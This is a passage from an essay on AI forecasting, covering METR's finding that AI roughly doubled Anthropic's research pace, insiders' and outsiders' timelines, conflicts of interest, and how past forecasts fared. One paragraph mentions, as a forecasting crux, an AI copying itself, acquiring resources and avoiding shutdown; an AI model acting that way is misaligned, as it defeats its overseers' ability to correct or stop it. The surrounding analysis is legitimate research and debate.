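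Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. This argument is much harder to make once the chart includes unreleased internal models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part a year earlier. AI was mostly helping people with their research, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

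Anthropic's staff gave a far larger figure for their own work. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

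With *s* = 12 and *f* = 0.55, the result is about 2. So if staff work took up 55% of the time needed to improve a model and waiting for computers took the other 45%, staff who were 12 times as fast would only roughly double the pace of improvement. They may also have overestimated their speed.

Readers can't check the most important parts of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights the finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal for forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even full publication might not settle the matter,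 because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI has published success rates on tasks rather than an overall speed-up. In November 2026, it estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, had completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

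These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved if researchers now delegate more ambitious tasks, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to avoid. OpenAI's September data also show that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

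Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, according to an October 2026 report by Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One Gemini model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

### Do company staff expect faster progress?

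Insiders probably do know something that others do not, but there is less evidence for this than one would expect. Anthropic's staff are far more optimistic than the public about AI making a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but nobody has published a comparison of a large group of company staff with outside experts on the same questions. LEAP includes too few company staff to settle the matter. Field and colleagues found company researchers less sceptical than academics, but they interviewed very few people. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that inside information caused it, since people who expect fast progress may be more likely to join an AI company.

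In January 2025 Amodei was already predicting broadly superhuman AI by 2026 or 2027. The acceleration that METR found came after October 2025, so it can't have been his reason. He may have been impressed by models that Anthropic had not yet released, but by the spring of 2026 the public had been using those models, or better ones, for a long time. If seeing them were enough to make a person expect human-level AI before 2030, many of the LEAP experts should have agreed with him by then, but their median date for AGI was still 2050.

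Amodei could reply that the experts saw the evidence and failed to appreciate it. That may be true, and Todd finds that experts' forecasts were too slow over this period. If so, the leaders interpreted the evidence better or were luckier, and their advantage didn't come from secret information.

### Do insiders agree with one another?

AI company leaders' forecasts for human-level AI differ less than their companies' accounts of what is happening internally. In October 2026, Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast to two to three years, and his company, DeepMind, reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research. Unless he disbelieves that data, his short timeline can't depend on having seen such a speed-up there.

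Even DeepMind's account isn't entirely settled. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October findings, though AI could have made an important contribution to the gains without making them come faster than before.

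Anthropic's own staff also had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Outside evaluators who have access to some of the company's figures don't always agree about them either. Anthropic says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents must have at least doubled the typical researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR, where Kwa works, reject his assumptions or his conclusion.

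Some of these differences may reflect real differences between companies. Anthropic could be getting more out of AI than DeepMind is, in which case both reports are accurate. But an outsider who wants to defer to insiders on how much AI is speeding up research still has to choose which insiders to believe.

### Do outsiders change their minds when they see the data?

METR's change of view is good evidence that inside information matters. In June 2026, with little access, METR (2026) found its results for Claude Mythos 5 consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". Five months later, after its long investigation inside Anthropic, it concluded that the pace of progress had doubled. The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because a model can be on a recent trend that is already faster than the historical one. Still, Mowshowitz reports that the METR team had not expected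 substantial acceleration.

Several forecasters then changed their views because METR had changed its own. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, had shortened its timelines only slightly. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with their most aggressive model. They said METR's report was the biggest single reason they now forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

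Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

But public evidence has also produced large revisions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) explained why Kokotajlo had brought one of his dates forward by more than a year, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date was for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. He cited newly released models and METR's published time horizons, which anyone could look up. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures. It attributed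 this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Mowshowitz hardly changed his forecast in November and was surprised that so many others did. He argues that people at the AI companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" about what their private information implied, so outsiders should already have taken it into account. He is partly right, because a listener can learn from company staff consistently saying that they expect rapid progress, even without seeing the data behind it. But staff might say this whatever the data showed, and METR's report was useful because METR had less reason to do so.

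The people who changed their forecasts most were also unrepresentative. The AI Futures Project already expected AI to transform the world soon, and its models assume that AI-assisted research feeds back into faster progress. News of a speed-up therefore shifts its forecast dates a lot. An economist who thinks hospitals and regulators will hold AI back could accept everything in METR's report and barely change a forecast for growth. We don't yet know whether the median LEAP expert's forecasts have changed at all.

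### Does sharing arguments close the gap?

If the groups disagreed because each knew something the other didn't, several weeks of detailed discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The results appeared in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

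The participants were 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read and discussed each other's arguments and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which narrowed the gap from about 25 percentage points to about 20.

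The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. Private information about the next few models is similar near-term evidence, so it would probably not have narrowed the gap much more.

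The two groups disagreed much less about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics thought such an outcome would take far longer than the worried group did.

This experiment predates most of the evidence on AI-assisted research, and someone who was unmoved by an argument about self-improving AI in 2023 might be moved by data on it in 2026. It was also about catastrophe rather than the arrival of human-level AI, and the worried experts weren't company leaders with inside information. But its result agrees with the XPT, in which four months of discussion changed few minds. People evidently don't get whatever they are missing from ordinary exchanges of arguments with the other side.

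### How closeness can mislead

Being close to AI research can also distort a person's judgement. Insiders see successes early and often because impressive results get passed around the company the same day, while an agent's failures attract less attention.

People are also poor at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so AI very probably speeds up programmers at Anthropic today. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust the figure of 12 from the Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) made a similar criticism of an earlier Anthropic report. It found that a survey of staff provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers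 to such questions.

OpenAI warns that the code and experiments in its own data are easy to count but hard to interpret, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as those counts. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than the year before.

The leaders' private information is also mostly about what AI can do. They learn little from it about how quickly a hospital will change its procedures or whether a regulator will approve a drug, and the economists are cautious because of questions like these. The companies have some useful data on which customers buy AI and how much they use it, but these data leave out the firms that considered the same product and decided to wait.

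## Do incentives and self-selection bend the forecasts?

Money probably makes the AI company leaders' forecasts somewhat too bold, but there is little evidence that the leaders are saying things they don't believe. Several of them were excited or worried about AI long before they had an AI model to sell. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to start or join an AI company. The other groups also have interests, which for many experts and superforecasters favour caution.

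| Group | What a forecast can bring | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | Investors, recruits, customers, influence over regulation | Lawsuits over statements in securities filings, and lost credibility |
| Domain experts | Grants, attention, standing among colleagues | Embarrassment, mainly for people who were wrong alone |
| Superforecasters | A good accuracy record and the paid work it leads to | A worse record, once the question settles |
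| The public | Nothing, in most polls | Nothing in the poll, though a worker who misjudges AI may train for the wrong job |

### Lying, wishful thinking and self-selection

A company leader may forecast human-level AI by 2029 without believing it, because investors like to hear it. He may also have come to believe it because it suits him, for instance by checking bad news for errors more carefully than good news. Or he may have already believed it and gone into AI for that reason. An interviewer could not tell from the forecast alone which explanation is right.

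Self-selection alone can produce large differences. Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified to work at AI companies, and 200 of them expect human-level AI by 2030. If 30% of those 200 join the companies, but only 5% of the other 800 do, the companies hire 60 people who expect it by 2030 and 40 who don't. People who expect it by 2030 are then 20% of the field but 60% of the staff, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. They could still be right, since they may have joined because they understood the technology better than other researchers did.

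Different evidence would support each explanation. If leaders are lying, their private estimates should be more cautious than their public ones. If their interests are changing their beliefs, people should become more optimistic after they receive shares, and less optimistic after they leave and sell them. If self-selection explains the gap, people should already have been optimistic when they were hired.

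A good study would ask applicants to AI companies for their forecasts, then ask both those hired and those rejected again a year later, but no such study seems to exist. Even this design would have a flaw, because the people hired would also have seen private information.

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, published a scenario of rapid AI progress in 2021, joined OpenAI the next year and left in 2024. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. He still forecasts very rapid progress. Self-selection fits his history better than lying or wishful thinking does, but he is only one person, and his willingness to give up that much money makes him atypical.

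### Conflicted forecasters in other fields

Researchers have studied stock analysts for decades because some work for banks that earn fees from the companies the analysts rate. In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared analysts' advice on newly listed American companies. Analysts at the bank that had led the share sale issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts elsewhere, and the shares they recommended did worse than those recommended by other analysts. Investors were partly aware of the conflict of interest, and share prices rose by 2.7% on a recommendation from the lead bank, compared with 4.4% on one from other analysts.

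Even that result doesn't prove that the analysts were lying, since a company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it. In 2014, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar tried to separate sincere optimism from deliberate distortion by comparing analysts' stock recommendations, which small investors tend to follow, with their earnings forecasts, which professionals read closely. A sincerely over-optimistic analyst should be optimistic in both, while one who is distorting on purpose should do so mainly in the recommendations, because small investors are easier to fool. They found many analysts who gave glowing recommendations alongside relatively sober earnings forecasts.

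Company founders are a closer parallel to the AI leaders. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg reported a survey of nearly 3,000 new American business owners. 81% of the owners put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, but only 39% gave a business like theirs the same odds. A third said they were certain to succeed. The owners had no reason to impress the researchers, so most were presumably sincere. But most people who thought their chances were poor would not have started a business, so the survey can't separate wishful thinking from self-selection.

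An experiment can separate the effect of incentives from self-selection by assigning people's interests at random. In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned pairs of people to act as plaintiff and defendant in negotiations over a real injury claim. Each person also guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. When people knew their role before reading the case, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the defendants', in a dispute over at most $100,000. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. Having a role for an hour or so changed how people read the evidence, and AI company leaders have held theirs for years, with far more money at stake.

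Given these studies, the leaders' forecasts are probably biased toward their interests. We can't use the studies to estimate the bias in years, because none of the analysts or litigants in them were forecasting anything like AGI.

### Do company leaders exaggerate to sell?

AI companies stand to gain billions of dollars from being believed. Anthropic reportedly priced its IPO at $83 per share on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026). Eight days earlier, it had expected a price between $70 and $78 (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to sell about 801 million shares itself, so if that number didn't change, it raised about $7 billion more than it would have at $74, the middle of that range.

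Anthropic also needs investors to believe in rapid progress for years to come. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share prospectus, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. It also finds that the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

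But these commitments are also evidence of sincerity, because a company that privately expected slow progress would be reckless to make them. Existing shareholders were offering less than 3% of the shares on sale. Anyone who kept their shares will lose money if the forecasts turn out to be hype, although much of the money at risk belongs to outside investors.

Some forecasts came shortly before funding rounds, but this is weak evidence that fundraising influenced them, because AI companies are nearly always raising money. Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion round about six weeks after Amodei's Davos forecast of January 2025. OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion at the end of March, less than three months after Altman's forecast for AGI. If a company raises money every nine months, a third of its chief executive's remarks will fall in the three months before a funding round by chance.

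Anthropic's share sale offers a somewhat better test because we know when the process began. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June 2026. If Amodei were adjusting his forecasts to please investors, they should have become bolder over the summer. But in September he called for a slowdown and gave no date for the models that worried him. This is only weak evidence against deliberate exaggeration, because he may have been following legal advice. US law limits how a company may promote itself before a share sale and makes it liable for false statements in its prospectus.

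Forecasts of disaster are harder to explain as marketing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Some critics reply that such warnings are boasts, since a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. The warnings may also help Anthropic recruit people who worry about AI. But they give governments a very good reason to restrict what the company sells, which makes them a risky form of publicity.

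The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weaker evidence than Amodei's own remarks, because they protect the company in court. An investor who has read about a danger can't easily sue for not having been told. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risk in the prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the risk section in the filing from Quantinuum, another technology company, ran to 50,400 words, so we can infer little from length alone about what Anthropic's leaders believe.

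Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger to make Anthropic look more like a normal company. The news site The State of AI attributes this kind of document to a legal bind. Describing the risk as Anthropic's staff do would give anyone who wants to sue a damaging admission, but saying less would contradict what one of its senior safety researchers has said on the record.

The forecasts of job losses fit the sales theory better. A product that replaces staff is worth a lot to their employer, even though mass unemployment would anger voters. A firm with 1,000 workers at $80,000 each could save $8 million a year by cutting a tenth of them, and an AI company could charge for part of that saving. But people who buy AI rather than sell it have issued similar warnings. Karger and colleagues quote Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who says that AI "will eliminate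 jobs".

Amodei's call for a slowdown is also partly in Anthropic's interest. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't slow down by itself and wants the whole industry to do it together. A general slowdown would hurt a company at or near the front much less than slowing down alone, and it might even help the company keep its lead. But it would make some of the computing power Anthropic has agreed to buy less useful.

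In 2025, Hassabis gave dates several years later than Amodei's. That fits quite well with the theory that leaders give whatever dates raise the most money, because Anthropic depended on outside investors, while Google can pay for Hassabis's research out of its advertising profits. The theory doesn't explain as well why Hassabis then shortened his forecast so much, when Google had no obvious new need for investors' money.

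The strongest evidence against lying is that several leaders held their views before there was much money in them. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in 2009 that human-level AI would probably arrive in the 2020s. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI and nine years before he founded xAI. Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced. These early statements support the self-selection explanation. But apart from Legg's, they mostly concern how important or dangerous AI would be, not when it would arrive, so commercial pressure could still have led the leaders to predict earlier dates later on.

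Staff surveys also suggest that the forecasts are sincere. An individual programmer gains almost nothing by exaggerating in a questionnaire, yet Anthropic's staff gave very bold forecasts when Sacher and colleagues surveyed them. Many expect AI to be able to do most of their own jobs, which is not usually what people hope for. Wishful thinking remains possible, since they may own shares that would make up for the lost salary, but deliberate deception by over a thousand employees seems implausible.

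### A risk report that understated progress

Anthropic has also published figures that make its progress look slower than it probably was. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said only that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, although its private central estimate was just under double.

The public statement was accurate if that estimate is right, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader told "less than two" might imagine 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models at the time was low.

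METR had found a similar fault in the previous report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 argument failed to account for the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. Mowshowitz notes that in late September, Anthropic published an estimate that AI was speeding up its work by at least 1.5 times. This estimate is hard to call wrong because it is only a minimum, but it was again on the low side of what METR later found.

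This is the opposite of what the sales theory predicts, since the private estimate was more impressive than the public one. It doesn't follow that Anthropic is unusually candid. The number two matters because of the company's own safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

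- The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power.

A company that would rather not announce crossing such a line has a reason to report lower figures. Anthropic may therefore benefit from making bold forecasts but giving modest figures when it reports on its own safety. The analysts who told small investors one thing and professionals another behaved similarly, though two or three cautious documents are too few to show that Anthropic does this habitually.

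In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its investigation of Anthropic, read her colleagues' report as showing that the company had already met it. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

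A simple explanation for the announcement is that METR had published its estimate of a doubling five days earlier, and leaving such an important fact out of the prospectus would have been legally dangerous. A more cynical explanation is that the announcement was advertising, since the company began pitching its shares to investors the same day.

Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are similarly ambiguous. If the company only wanted to impress investors, it would have had a reason to publish its most striking evidence. But redacted evidence can also impress investors, and nobody can check it.

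### Caution among experts and superforecasters

Domain experts have interests that could push their forecasts in different directions. A computer scientist may find it easier to get grants if AI looks important, and a researcher who studies AI risk needs funders to believe the risk is real. An economist who forecasts 20% growth may look gullible to her colleagues, whereas if she forecasts 2.5% and is badly wrong, nearly all of them will have been wrong too.

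In a 2000 paper, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon measured this kind of pressure among stock analysts. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making forecasts far from the consensus, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Young economists hoping for tenure may well do the same, although LEAP's experts have less to fear because many are already eminent.

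The survey results suggest that professional interests have only a modest effect on forecasts. Computer scientists, economists and industry staff have different things to gain, but Murphy and colleagues found that profession explained little of the disagreement in LEAP. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group, including AI company staff, expected near-term economic growth of about 2.5% a year. Few industry staff took part, so this is stronger evidence about the experts than about the companies.

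Superforecasters are supposed to be the group whose incentives favour the truth. On short-term questions they are, because the Brier score punishes anyone who reports a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, so she can't avoid it. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if she says what she thinks.

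The penalty is small, however. Suppose she believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 but says 20%, because 40% would sound silly to her fellow forecasters. Her expected score on that question worsens from 0.24 to 0.28. If the question is one of a hundred in her record, her average worsens by only 0.0004, and not until 2050, whereas her colleagues may think less of her as soon as she says 40%.

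We don't know that superforecasters shade their answers in this way. Their AGI forecasts have moved a long way since 2022, perhaps because early dates have become respectable among them, or simply because they have seen better AI. But their track record on questions that resolved within a year gives little assurance that they are honest, let alone accurate, about a question that resolves in 2050.

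### The public's stake

Most opinion polls don't reward accuracy, so people can use their answers to express approval or anger. In experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Many people had evidently been answering to support their party, even though they knew or suspected that the facts were different.

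Some of the 71% of Americans who tell Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years may likewise be expressing dislike of AI rather than making a forecast. Pollsters can't pay them for accuracy until the 20 years are up, but they could ask for forecasts of next year's employment and test whether offering to pay for accuracy changes the answers.

People's stake in their jobs could also bias what they believe about AI. Some workers might overestimate what AI can do because they are frightened, while others might prefer not to think about it and so underestimate it. The public in LEAP forecasts slower progress than the experts do, which fits avoidance better than fear. But inattention to AI would produce the same result, as with the public's other slow forecasts.

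### Who pays for the surveys and evaluations

Karger and colleagues paid for their survey with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation has also been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, and it spends heavily on reducing the risk of a catastrophe from AI. It might therefore welcome evidence that AI will soon be powerful and dangerous, but the survey's median forecast of 2.5% growth was not that kind of evidence.

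A funder is more likely to influence which questions get asked. A foundation that worries about catastrophe will pay for forecasts of catastrophe, and people who share its worries will be more willing to spend hours on them. LEAP's respondents were twice as likely to have ties to effective altruism as the people it invited, though correcting for this hardly changed the results. Pew, which gets most of its money from a charitable trust with no special focus on AI, asks more about jobs, schools and elections.

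METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because its evaluations depend on access to the company's data. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For the longer investigation in the autumn, METR had sole control over its conclusions, while Anthropic decided which evidence readers could see. Many of METR's staff took the job because they think advanced AI could be dangerous, and they may be quicker than others to see an acceleration. METR's criticism of the August report goes against its interest in good relations with Anthropic, but it would fit a tendency among its staff to see acceleration.

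## How the forecasts have turned out

Since 2022, AI has mostly improved faster than experts, superforecasters and the public expected, and somewhat slower than AI company leaders expected. Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a more mixed record, and most long-range forecasts can't be checked until 2030 or later.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT contains the oldest forecasts about AI that experts and superforecasters made on the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like ranking 97th out of 100.

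Individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the trend rule.

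The AI questions went badly for both groups. The table shows the probabilities they gave to AI doing as well as it did.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
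| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Well-calibrated forecasters are surprised by high scores about as often as by low ones, so over many questions these probabilities should average around 50%. Both groups were far below that, superforecasters much further than the other group. But all four results reflect the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

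By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

AI and climate specialists both expected more from their own field's technology than the superforecasters did, which made the AI specialists more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate specialists less accurate. The AI specialists' greater accuracy may therefore be partly due to specialists' general optimism about their own fields.

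Experts haven't always underestimated AI progress. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those forecasts with what AI could do about six years later and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". Most of the large underestimates came afterwards.

### LEAP's early results

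The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published a full accuracy report for LEAP yet. The broadest comparison so far comes from Todd, who is on the LEAP panel. He argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he isn't neutral, but he also reports where his own forecasts failed. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, and that experts did better but still underestimated it.

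| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming contest problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by about the start of 2026 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | All groups: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
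| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath. The experts answered in the summer of 2025, and AI passed the score they expected in five years after little more than one year. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

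The programming result is less certain. GPT-5.2 solved five of fifteen problems (33%), while Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. That would be eight problems, so he may be describing a different model's result on the same set. The experts' forecast for 2026 was 14%, or about two problems, which was much too low on either figure. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had solved one problem each, and that together they had solved three different problems. So the best score rose from one problem to five, but the number of problems that at least one model had solved rose only from three to five.

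Revenue also grew faster than expected. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026. By then, Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales multiplied up to a full year) was about $65 billion. But Todd thinks his own median forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies together, may prove too high.

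Participants who forecast that 4% of work would be AI-assisted at the end of 2025 underestimated how much people would use AI, but they may have overestimated how fast that use would grow. They had seen the outdated baseline of 2%, so they were expecting use to double in about a year. It actually rose by about 40%, from a corrected 4.1% to 5.7%. The comparison is rough because 4.1% is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

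Forecasts of the METR time horizon failed in much the same way as those for mathematics, even when an expert on AI forecasting made them. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take people 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. Her likely range was 15 to 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that a model released within weeks reached about 12 hours, which made her forecast look much too conservative by early March. METR's estimate for that model was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the tests contain few tasks that long.

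Her written predictions for 2026 have also dated quickly. She reviewed them five months before the end of the year in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had said AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and a run of AI proofs led her to think she had been wrong. When she looked more closely, she found it less clear whether she had been.

### The Millennium Prize question

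The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help solve one. The median expert said about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

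Todd reports that the AI researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were more cautious still, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

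Low forecasts may still score well because of how LEAP settles the question. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. It can't approve a 2026 proof by 2027, so anyone who gave a low probability for 2027 will score well. The institute took seven years to approve Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes that long again, the answer for 2030 will also be "no".

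Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of these rules. He gave 2030 a 40% chance, about twice the median of either the experts or the other superforecasters. The biggest influence on his forecast was Demis Hassabis, who had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland suspects that the rules lowered other people's forecasts. A forecast of 20% could reflect either doubt about AI or an expectation that the committee would be slow.

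### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, shows how well people with short timelines predict the near future. Its 421 participants came mostly through social media and the site's newsletter. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

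Participants forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their answers with the results.

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
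| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

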